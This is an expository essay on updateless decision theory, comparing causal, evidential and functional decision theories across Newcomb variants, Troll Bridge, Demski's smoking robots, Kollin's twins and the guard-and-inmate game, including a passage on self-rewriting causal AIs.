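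Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, seem to contradict the one-boxing verdict even more directly. They prove that a causal agent expects the same thing to happen next whether she supposes a change in her next act or in her whole future policy. She therefore gains no influence by choosing a policy instead of an act. Tom Everitt is also an author of the paper by MacDermott and colleagues.

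The two papers use different graphs. In the 2015 graph, a hidden state of the world, which includes the contents of the box, influences both the agent's acts and what she receives. Her policy has no node. Supposing a different policy means setting each of her future acts directly, which cuts the arrows from the hidden state to those acts and leaves the hidden state unchanged. In the 2023 graph, the policy is a node that influences the prediction.

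Each graph is right for some predictors and wrong for others:

| What the predictor examined | What the causal agent supposes she changes | Chance the box is full if she one-boxes | Chance if she two-boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her policy, once she had settled it | Her policy | 99% | 1% | one box |
| Her genes | Her policy | p | p | both boxes |
| Her genes | Her genes, from a standpoint before birth | 99% | 1% | one box |

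So the verdicts don't conflict. The agent performs the same operation each time, and the result depends on what the predictor looked at and what the agent supposes she can change.

MacDermott and colleagues' verdict on the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma supports this reading. Updateless CDT defects in that case because only a common cause, the shared source code, links the two programs. When the predictor goes by DNA, genes are the common cause of the agent's policy and the prediction, and neither of these causes the other. By the same reasoning, updateless CDT takes both boxes against this predictor.

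MacDermott and colleagues also describe an experiment that could reveal which graph is right. An experimenter would randomly assign decision rules to people and record how much they win. If the predictor scans people after the assignment, 99% of those with a one-boxing rule will find the box full. If it uses DNA samples from their birth, the box will be full equally often whichever rule people receive.

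Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a person's rule, because her disposition to take one box has earlier causes. If her rule is the state of her brain this morning, a prediction made last week doesn't depend on it. If it includes whatever in her genes led to that state, changing the rule means changing the genes, which also changes a prediction based on her DNA.

A causal agent's prior standpoint therefore involves two dates. The date of her beliefs determines what evidence she sets aside, and the date of her policy determines what the policy can influence. Because ur-priors contain no evidence, adopting them moves the date of her beliefs back as far as possible, but it doesn't change the date of her policy. She can set aside everything she has learned and still regard a prediction made before her birth as beyond her influence. An evidential agent needs only the date of her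 beliefs.

Meacham's claim that cohesive theories escape the argument from winnings is true of the evidential version, but not always of the causal version. If the prediction came before the agent's birth, the causal version takes both boxes and usually leaves her with $1,000, as CDT does.

A causal theorist could avoid this result by having the agent choose her policy from an earlier standpoint. Cooper and colleagues mention one before the agent's birth, from which she imagines choosing her own genes. They note that if the standpoint is early enough for all the dependence to be causal, the causal and evidential calculations agree. But it is hard to say why the agent should stop at any particular standpoint. Nobody can really choose her genes, and if the agent may imagine choosing them, she may as well imagine choosing something earlier that caused them.

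### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 1982 Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so we can ask which theory each one recommends. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending if following it is among the strategies the theory rates best. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory always passes this test, even for agents who expect to keep their memories and values and to act as their theory directs. Evidential agents would rather be people who leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb, and an Eve who follows causal theory would rather be someone who stops eating.

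A causal agent who can sign contracts can commit herself to taking one box. Everitt and colleagues offer their agents a contract before they choose in Newcomb's problem. It costs $300,000, and anyone who signs it has to pay $2,000 if she later takes both boxes. The penalty is larger than the $1,000 she would gain, so a causal agent who has signed takes one box. If she signs before the prediction, the predictor will probably foresee this, and with a 99% accurate predictor she expects $690,000 instead of $11,000. If the prediction has already happened, signing would only lose her $301,000 (the fee plus the $1,000 she would give up), so she doesn't sign. Evidential agents never sign, because they take one box anyway.

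An AI that can edit its own code has an easier option. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal AI that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The AI can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, rewriting itself to cooperate raises its expected score from 1 to 2, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it has no reason to rewrite itself at time 3, even though its preferences are the same, because changing its own code would no longer change the copy's.

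Soares and Fallenstein infer from this that a causal agent rewriting itself at any time t would become an agent that always does what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at t. This is updateless CDT with its policy dated to the moment of the rewrite.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined the rewritten agent, the agent takes one box. If the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what it would turn into, the rewritten agent takes both. The predictor may have foreseen the rewritten agent's act with the same accuracy in both cases.

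A causal agent that can rewrite itself won't choose to become an agent that always takes one box. Let p be the probability that a predictor working from the old code has already filled the box. An agent that always takes one box then expects p × $1,000,000, while an agent that takes both boxes with such predictors expects $1,000 more. The rewrite can't causally affect p, so the causal agent prefers to make the exception.

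The date of the forecast matters less than what the forecast depends on. If a predictor makes its forecast a year after the rewrite but uses a copy of the code from before the rewrite, the rewritten agent would still take both boxes.

In a problem they call Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. It repeats the earlier virus case, in which the virus costs both sides $150 million unless the AI trader pays $100 million, except that the researcher now works from the trader's original source code. The trader can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the trader were bound to refuse to pay, and the researcher could deduce this from the old code, the researcher would not release the virus.

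A causal trader doesn't rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher's decision depends on what a copy of the old code would do, and the trader can't change that copy now. If the trader is sure the copy would stay willing to pay, it expects the virus to come anyway, and it expects to lose $150 million if it has bound itself to refuse and $100 million if it hasn't. It would pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it. Soares and Fallenstein add that an updateless version of CDT still pays the researcher, just as Meacham's causal agent takes both boxes when the prediction was made before she existed. They conclude that programmers can't rely on a causal AI to repair its own decision theory, because the repair wouldn't cover anything that depends on its original code.

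The rewritten agent is at least stable, since it has no reason to rewrite itself again. According to Arbital, it and any agents it creates keep giving special importance to the moment when the first CDT agent wrote the new code. That moment differs from others only because the agent had the chance to edit itself then.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim for FDT, that as far as they know, an FDT agent never wants to become a different kind of agent in a fair problem. A problem is fair if the payoff depends on how agents behave and not on which theory they use to decide. An FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter doesn't wish to follow CDT temporarily, because she reasons that if FDT agents gave in, she would get more such letters.

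### Plans, resolve and UDT

When Meacham wrote, philosophers already had several theories of why someone should stick to a plan. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice, in which an agent carries out the plan she adopted, even at a point where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intention and planning treats intentions as commitments that people have reason not to keep reconsidering. In David Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", an agent assesses whole courses of action and keeps to one as long as she expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it.

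Meacham points out that all three require something of the agent beforehand, such as a plan, a commitment or the willpower to carry it through. Cohesive theory doesn't, because the agent can work out the best strategy when she has to act. This makes a difference in counterfactual mugging, where the agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to stick to, so resolve gives her no reason to pay. An evidential cohesive agent pays, and so does a causal one if her strategy can influence Omega's prediction.

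Gauthier's test is also narrower because it lets an agent drop a plan if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller keeps to her plan to pay the driver, because if she had never intended to pay, she would have died in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, someone who planned to pay and then sees tails may drop the plan, because paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never made it.

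In the Garden, planning theories have an advantage over cohesive ones. Meacham says that if Eve planned to stop after a million pieces, the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen oblige her to stop there, whereas the cohesive theories only permit it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would object that if she can still reconsider, she has a compelling reason to take the next piece.

Cohesive theory is much closer to UDT, which Wei Dai had proposed a year earlier. Both use the prior to choose a whole policy. But a strategy in cohesive theory belongs to one person, whereas UDT also counts everything else that computes the same decision function. That relation does not depend on time, so when a predictor examined a UDT agent's code makes no difference to the agent.

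Meacham sketches a way to coordinate different people, called global cohesive decision theory. A global strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each person does her part in the global strategy that scores best. The scoring uses a single objective ur-prior, so there is no need to decide whose credences to use. The proposal therefore depends on objective Bayesianism, whereas UDT agents coordinate because they run the same algorithm.

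## Does the type of dependence still matter once a theory is updateless?

When agents choose policies using their prior beliefs, most disputes between evidential and causal theories disappear. The three updateless theories disagree about only one of the five problems in the earlier table, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an exact copy, updateless CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each, while updateless EDT and FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

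So it still matters whether an agent counts only physical causes. It is much harder to say whether the choice between the other two types of dependence matters. Updateless EDT agents condition on their policy, while FDT agents intervene on the output of their decision function.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". But they think Newcomb's problem was the wrong example for Lewis to choose, since cohesive and functional theories agree with EDT there. XOR blackmail is a better example against updateful EDT, whose agents pay the blackmailer, but updateless EDT agents refuse. A critic of EDT therefore needs a case in which even updateless evidential agents go wrong.

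### The trouble with the smoking case

The traditional candidate is the smoking case, in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. CDT agents who enjoy smoking smoke, because smoking does them no harm. EDT agents are supposed to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene.

One reply is the "tickle defence". If the gene works by giving people an urge to smoke, an agent who notices the urge already has evidence that she carries the gene. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke if she enjoys it.

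*Smoking Lesion Steelman* argues that the smoking lesion story contradicts itself. People with the gene are supposed to smoke more often, but if everyone follows EDT and knows the statistics, nobody has a reason to smoke. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski raises the same objection for CDT. If you follow CDT and know it, you expect to smoke whether or not you have the gene, so you can't believe both that the statistics are right and that they apply to you. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's beliefs match what happens when similar agents face it. He thinks we can meaningfully compare two theories on a problem that is calibrated for both.

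### Robots that don't know their own tastes

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the case by building the strongest version of it. Demski imagines robots with two parts, one that holds the robot's beliefs and one that uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to choose an act. The first part doesn't know the utility function and can't observe the second part at work, so the robot has no tickle to notice and can learn its preferences only from its acts.

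A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot, smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers. Smoking is worth 10 to smoke-lovers and −1 to the others, because cigarettes cost money. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes, and no others. The robots know all this, but they haven't seen the list.

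| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of destruction whatever it does. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes.

The evidential robots' choice is more complicated, because smoking is stronger evidence of being a smoke-lover when more smoke-lovers smoke. Demski has every robot act at random on rare occasions, so there are always a few smokers of both kinds. If smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of being one, and they would all start. If they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would all stop.

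The stable result lies between these two. A reader of the post worked it out and checked it with a simulation. When the two kinds are equally common, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others smoke by accident. About 60% of smokers are then smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining. If accidents happen once in a thousand choices, 99.85% of smoke-lovers abstain. The hunter destroys all smoke-lovers anyway, so those that abstain end up with −100, while smoke-lovers that follow CDT end up with −90.

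Being updateless doesn't help the robots, because they have seen nothing that bears on their own type. Demski says there is no position more ignorant than their own from which they could choose, or at least no useful one. They can't adopt the policy "smoke if you are a smoke-lover", because a policy assigns acts to observations and they never observe their type. That policy would solve their problem, since adopting it would give a robot no evidence about its type.

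Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thinks it is a fair extrapolation from current AI systems and a fair model of how little people know about their own values. The broader idea is that an agent who could condition on every input to her decision would get the same answer from EDT and CDT. Real agents can't, so under EDT they may mistake a correlation between the act and a hidden input for a reason to act, whereas CDT ignores that correlation.

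### The same robots, with CDT losing

Another reader of the post changed the payoffs so that the causal robots make the mistake. The robots no longer care about being destroyed. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking, then loses 100 to illness unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is worth −100 to the other robots, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. But the hunter is certain to come for a smoke-lover, and smoking would have been worth 10. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that the others never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore expects about 10 from smoking, and smokes.

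However, the evidential robots succeed only if they are already in the right habit. Suppose smoke-lovers have so far smoked only by accident. Then smoking is no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and it is worth −40 to an evidential robot too. Smoke-lovers smoke only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers.

A third reader defended the causal robots by retelling the story. In a kingdom of good and evil people, a magic sword helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person who can't tell which kind she is, and knows that half the kingdom is evil, should leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but the robots have no such feelings. On this view, CDT gives the best advice available to an agent that knows so little about itself.

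The reader who reversed the payoffs blamed the robots' expected-value calculation, not evidential reasoning. An evidential robot treats its type as unknown when it estimates its chance of destruction, but then values every outcome by its actual tastes. If it treated its type as unknown throughout, it would value the outcomes for each type by that type's tastes. In Demski's original version, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Every robot would smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and the conflict with CDT would disappear.

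Demski thought that a theory should be able to use what an act reveals without treating the act as control over one's tastes, and suggested a rule for choices between two acts. The agent supposes she has taken an act, updates her beliefs, and asks how much better that act is than the alternative given those beliefs. This rule makes smoke-lovers smoke in the original version, where they gain 10 by smoking and lose 10 by abstaining. The rule fails in the reversed version, because a robot that supposes it has abstained thinks it is probably not a smoke-lover, so abstaining seems to save it from a terrible illness.

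### Troll Bridge

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that to make evidential and causal theories really differ, "we have to go to Troll Bridge". Demski's post *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat. In the problem, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

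The dumb reason comes from a safety measure. An evidential agent can't condition on an act she is certain she won't perform. One fix is the "chicken rule", under which she performs any act she becomes certain she won't perform. Her certainty would then be wrong, so a consistent agent never reaches such certainty. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of this rule.

Suppose the agent can prove theorems about her own reasoning and believes what she proves. She can argue as follows:

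1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gives −10.
2. I would then prefer the stream, so the only thing that could make me cross is the chicken rule.
3. If the chicken rule makes me cross, the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Applied to this argument, the theorem gives a proof that crossing gives −10, so the agent takes the stream. She would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost her only a millionth of a point, so she isn't weighing a risk. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

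Yet the bridge is safe for any agent whose reason for crossing is that crossing looks better. The agent's mistake resembles refusing to smoke because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Crossing would be a sign that her reasoning is faulty, so she stays off the bridge as if that would prevent the fault. An agent who intervened on her function's output could suppose that she crosses, hold fixed whether her reasoning is sound, and accept a small risk.

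Demski claimed only that versions of FDT "will often succeed" on Troll Bridge. Nobody has a general account of the suppositions FDT relies on, and Eisenstat first posed Troll Bridge as an objection to one proposed account, which relied on the lengths of proofs. So Troll Bridge is a problem for conditioning and also for some ways of intervening.

The case depends on an agent who trusts her own proofs and sometimes acts on a chicken rule or at random. An agent trained by trial and error, who proves nothing, will keep crossing if she starts out expecting it to go well. Another reader thought refusing to cross might be sane, because in a purely logical version the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and a consistent logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Demski agreed that the reasoning wasn't obviously pathological, but compared it to chess, where a player has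 to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* raises the possibility that deciding from the prior might help if the agent could set aside a proof as easily as the result of a coin toss. If we could build a prior ignorant enough of mathematics, evidential agents might never need to intervene on anything, but such a prior may be impossible.

### Twins who reason slightly differently

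Sylvester Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) describes a problem that favours conditioning. The usual argument for cooperating assumes that both twins run exactly the same function. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can only approximate an ideal theory, and two agents will probably do so differently. One might estimate expected utilities from random samples while the other uses rules of thumb.

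In Kollin's graph, an arrow runs from the ideal theory to each twin's approximation of it, and another from each approximation to that twin's act. No arrow connects the two approximations, so if an FDT agent supposes that her own function returns "cooperate", her twin's act doesn't change. Defecting then earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so both defect. If she follows updateless EDT instead, cooperating is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what her twin will do.

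Suppose each twin does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the agent initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. If she cooperates, the chance that her twin does too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and if she defects it is 18%. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $820,000 and defecting has one of $181,000, so she cooperates.

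These sums would change if she worked out what the ideal theory recommends. Her twin would then have a 90% chance of following the recommendation whatever she did, and the evidential agent would defect as well. Kollin accounts for this by requiring that nothing the agent knows blocks the correlation. An evidential agent who finds the ideal answer has to set it aside to keep cooperating, which brings back the problem of being updateless about reasoning.

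The FDT agent might reply that her twin could happen to run the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to matter, because there may be infinitely many approximations and the slightest difference separates them. How likely a match must be for her to cooperate depends on the payoffs. With $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection, a 0.1% chance of a match would be enough. In the version where the twins score 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, and a lone defector scores 3 to the other's 0, she would need a 50% chance.

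Lower stakes make cooperation harder for the evidential agent too. In the points version, she cooperates only if doing so raises the chance that her twin cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. It raises that chance by 64 points if the twins follow the ideal theory 90% of the time, but by only 36 points if they follow it 80% of the time, in which case they defect.

Another reply is that both twins might follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems, including this one, and approximate it only on hard ones. Kollin answers that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard in the same place, because a decision function is a complete table of answers, and two tables that differ in one entry are different functions.

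This is the weakest step in the argument. If the twins handle this problem identically, it is hard to see why a disagreement about an unrelated problem should matter. A reader similarly objected that a shared function in a causal graph is a modelling device, which an agent can use wherever it accurately models what depends on her choice.

But that reply leaves FDT without a rule for when two agents share a function. Levinstein and Soares wrote that a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm will act as she does, but Kollin found no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. In the discussion below *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a commenter calls the theory "Self-FDT" until this problem is solved, because its agents reliably cooperate only with copies that have identical source code.

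The same difficulty affects Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is just a good psychologist, it may not be running anything like the agent's function, so an FDT agent might take both boxes. If its forecast comes from a model that approximates the agent's reasoning, the forecast depends on her function, so she takes only one box.

Updatelessness can repair the mismatch that arises when the players have different payoffs. Even two perfect FDT agents then face different problems, so neither is choosing the other's act. But each can choose a policy as if she didn't yet know which player she would be, and both then choose the same policy, "cooperate whichever player I am". This doesn't work if the twins approximate FDT in different ways, because they compute different functions even before they learn which player they are.

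Evidential reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two agents with little computing power may fail to notice how closely their choices match, and the choices of programs developed from different starting principles may not match at all. Kollin concludes only that updateless EDT is preferable to FDT, other things being equal, for anyone who wants agents to cooperate with similar opponents. Kollin starts from that aim and denies that there is a neutral measure by which one theory is better.

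### Is conditioning good enough?

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT, for making decisions and for studying the incentives of machine learning systems. An updateless EDT agent needs to know only how well agents with each decision rule tend to do, which she could learn by observing them, whereas no known experiment reveals the logical probabilities that an FDT agent needs. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories disagree only about problems whose set-up is questionable, such as the smoking case. A well-defined problem in which updateless EDT agents clearly choose badly and FDT agents choose well would count against their view. Demski's robots are too badly designed to be a convincing example. Troll Bridge is a better example, though it requires an unusual agent. The two theories also disagree about Kollin's twins, but updateless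 EDT does better in that case.

Conditioning is also enough to give an updateless agent some of the stability that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define updateless decision theory using only conditional expectations. Their agent picks the policy π that maximises E[U | my policy is π], and they prove that it never strictly prefers a policy of rewriting itself. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so for every policy that includes rewriting, another policy behaves the same without it and is worth just as much.

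The proof covers an agent that fixes its whole policy in a single calculation, which no powerful agent could realistically do. Extending it to an agent that chooses one act at a time requires stronger assumptions. One is roughly that the agent can estimate how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Neither result covers agents with limited computing power. Such agents' early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so there is little reason to do what those beliefs would have recommended.

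Scott Garrabrant expects the disagreement to come from these limits. He told Carlsmith that to make updateless evidential and causal agents differ, "you need to cheat" by giving the agent strange beliefs that no perfect Bayesian would have. He was discussing agents who identify with their algorithm, so the two agree about exact copies. A perfect Bayesian already knows whatever its act would reveal (the tickle defence), but all real agents have such strange beliefs. Garrabrant considers EDT correct in the way Bayesian reasoning is correct, and CDT "an uglier thing" that gives the same answers in ideal conditions and is better suited to non-ideal ones.

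On this view, no problem about ideal reasoners could decide between the two, so evidence has to come from agents with realistic flaws. The robots and Troll Bridge are therefore relevant despite their odd designs, as are Kollin's twins, which support the opposite conclusion. Demski hopes for a general proof that CDT does better whenever an agent can't condition on all the inputs to its decision, since that might persuade even an evidential agent. The reversed robot case suggests that any such proof would need further assumptions.

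Garrabrant holds that updateless EDT is right for ideal agents, but that an agent pretending to be ideal can go catastrophically wrong. Demski calls this conflict "Scott's Paradox" and expects it to disappear once we have a notion of rationality that gives good advice to limited agents.

Wei Dai prefers to condition on a statement such as "this source code outputs this policy", using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Dai finds this more elegant than reasoning with causal graphs and knows of no compelling argument for using the graphs instead. Dai accepts that the evidential version has unsolved problems and supports work on the causal one as an alternative. It isn't settled what conditioning means here, because an agent's code has only one possible output, and the agent has to assign probabilities to the others before it has worked out that they are impossible.

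## Is functional decision theory, as published, updateless?

MacDermott and colleagues classify FDT as an updateless theory that chooses policies, and write it as E[U | do(rule)]. Yudkowsky and Soares published a different formula in 2017. An agent who follows it doesn't condition on what she has observed, so in that sense the published theory is updateless. But she chooses only the output of her decision function for the observation she has made, rather than a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies, but mention it only in footnotes.

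### The printed formula

In the 2017 paper, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is everything she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. She picks the act a with the highest score:

- EDT: E[V | OBS = x, ACT = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

EDT and CDT agents both condition on OBS = x. In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of the node where the agent intervenes, FDT(P, G, x), which is the output of the FDT procedure on inputs P, G and x. If the agent observes y instead, she keeps the same P and intervenes on FDT(P, G, y).

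In Transparent Newcomb, an FDT agent's graph has one node for her output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. The forecast depends on the first node and determines what she sees, and therefore which output her body carries out. When she sees the million, she intervenes on the "full" node, and the forecast changes with it. She therefore leaves the $1,000, whereas a CDT agent conditions on the million and takes both boxes.

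The paper's formula for the FDT agent mistakenly includes "OBS = full" beside the intervention, as if she conditioned on seeing a full box. If she did, she would take both boxes. But the sums that follow include the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and she sees an empty box, and in the same passage Yudkowsky and Soares write that their FDT agent "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution".

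Other passages are less clear. The paper first defines expected utility for all three theories as a sum over outcomes o of P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o), where x is the agent's observations and the hooked arrow means "if she did a, o would follow". A post called *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* cites the x in this formula as a reason to doubt that FDT is totally updateless. This is a weak reason, because x follows a semicolon, not a conditioning bar, and the paper later defines the arrow separately for each theory. The paper's description of the formula is harder to reconcile with FDT. It describes P(a ↪ o; x) as the probability of o in a scenario where the agent acts after receiving observations x, but an FDT agent's sums include scenarios in which she never receives x.

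They also mention that an agent's model of the world might be, for example, a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". An FDT agent who used such a distribution as her P would be updating, even though her formula has no term for updating.

Whether an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging, which the paper doesn't discuss, depends on P. She intervenes on her output for "tails", and Omega's forecast depends on that output. She pays if P is what she believed before the toss, but refuses if P already includes the news that the coin landed tails. An FDT agent with an updated P is therefore more or less a TDT agent, as Demski observed.

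Transparent Newcomb can't show which kind of P the authors intended, because TDT agents take one box there too. The case they call mechanical blackmail is a better test. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it were published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of the people who would refuse.

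From the prior standpoint, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the blackmail letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes it $1,100.)

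An agent who updated on the letter couldn't settle on refusing. If she were sure that she would refuse, the letter would prove that the blackmailer had made a mistake, and the mistake doesn't depend on her decision function. Taking it as given, she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. Like the result of Nesov's coin toss, the mistake is a matter of luck that she learns about but can't change by her choice. An agent who still refuses is judging from the prior, so P must be meant as a prior.

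### The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*

Levinstein and Soares give less evidence in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They score an act by summing P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s) over the possible states of the world s, and they list the agent's observations among the inputs to her algorithm. The formula has no term for conditioning on an observation, but neither does their CDT formula, and CDT agents update. The missing term therefore doesn't settle whether FDT agents update, since P could be a distribution that the agent has already updated.

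Their treatment of XOR blackmail doesn't settle whether FDT is updateless. The agent has the letter, yet the FDT sum covers four states of the world, including two in which no letter came. But a TDT agent's sum could include those states as well, because she recalculates whether the letter would have come if she had returned a different output. The FDT agent's refusal doesn't settle the question either, since refusing is the better choice whether or not she updates.

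Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as "structurally very much like" CDT apart from the kind of dependence it uses. They add in a footnote that their favoured version has "a few more important differences", but they don't explain them. Someone who read only their paper could reasonably conclude that FDT is CDT with a different graph, which is the theory MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT.

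### The guard and the inmate

Yudkowsky and Soares write in two footnotes that in their preferred version the agent intervenes on her function as a whole. She chooses a policy, then applies it to what she has observed. They expected this to make a difference only in some problems with several agents, and in none of the problems in their paper.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* offers a problem in which it is supposed to matter. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. The guard always gets one point more than the inmate would get in her position:

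| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

The two copies have made different observations, so in the printed formula they intervene on different nodes. When the guard supposes that her function returns "cooperate" for "you are the guard", its output for "you are the inmate" does not change. Defecting then gets her 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate likewise finds that defecting is better for her, so they both defect, and the inmate gets −1 and the guard 0. If both had followed the policy "cooperate in either role", the inmate would have got 3 and the guard 4.

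Even if the two outputs have something in common, such as a deeper computation that produces both, supposing a different output for the guard changes nothing about that computation or about the inmate. The reason, according to the post, is that intervening on a node cuts the arrows leading into it.

An agent who knew she was about to play this game would rather commit to the cooperative policy than follow the printed formula. The post argues that the formula therefore fails the paper's own standard, since the paper criticises CDT for advising agents to stop using it. A commenter pointed out the footnote about policies. The post's author agreed that the preferred version avoids the problem, and was "a little disappointed" that it wasn't the version in the paper.

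The argument has a gap, however. The post assumes that FDT is updateless, but its guard counts only the guard's payoffs, which amounts to having updated on her role. If she hasn't updated, she has an even chance of being either copy, and in half the cases she is an inmate facing a guard who runs her own function. Her output for "you are the guard" affects her payoff in those cases too:

| Output for the inmate | Guard's output: cooperate | Guard's output: defect |
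|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 |
| Defect | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |

Cooperating is better by at least a point whatever the function returns for the inmate, and the same is true of the inmate's output. So two agents who follow the published formula with a real prior both cooperate, even though each chooses only one output.

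Choosing a policy doesn't help if the players have updated on their roles. The guard then thinks the best policy is to defect as guard and cooperate as inmate, which would get her 6. The inmate prefers the reverse, so both defect. The dilemma therefore depends on whether the players update, not on whether they choose policies.

### Red and blue rooms

A commenter in the thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* described a different kind of problem, which needs the policy version. Two people who run the same decision function wake up, one in a red room and the other in a blue room, and each presses button A or button B. If they press different buttons, they get $100 each.

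The person in the red room does best to press A if the function returns B for "blue", and B if it returns A. If she has no idea which it returns, each button is worth $50 to her. If she and the other person both break the tie by pressing the first button on the list, they both press A and get nothing. Someone choosing a policy sees that "A if red, B if blue" and its reverse are each worth $100. She also has to break a tie, but the other person is choosing from the same list of policies, so if they break it in the same way, they press different buttons.

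Leaving the colour of the room open doesn't remove the difficulty, because the two people want the same thing and neither colour favours one of them. The two problems therefore separate the two features:

| The agents | Guard and inmate | Red and blue rooms |
|---|---|---|
| update and choose one output | both defect | may press the same button |
| update and choose a policy | both defect | get $100 each |
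| don't update and choose one output | both cooperate | may press the same button |
| don't update and choose a policy | both cooperate | get $100 each |

The commenter thought the footnotes were wrong to say that policies matter only when there are several agents. One person can face the same problem if she wakes with amnesia in differently coloured rooms on two days and wins only if she presses a different button each day. She can also face it if a predictor forecasts what she would have pressed in a room of the other colour. Nate Soares replied, apparently through Rob Bensinger, that every case he knew of involved some sort of coordination between agents.

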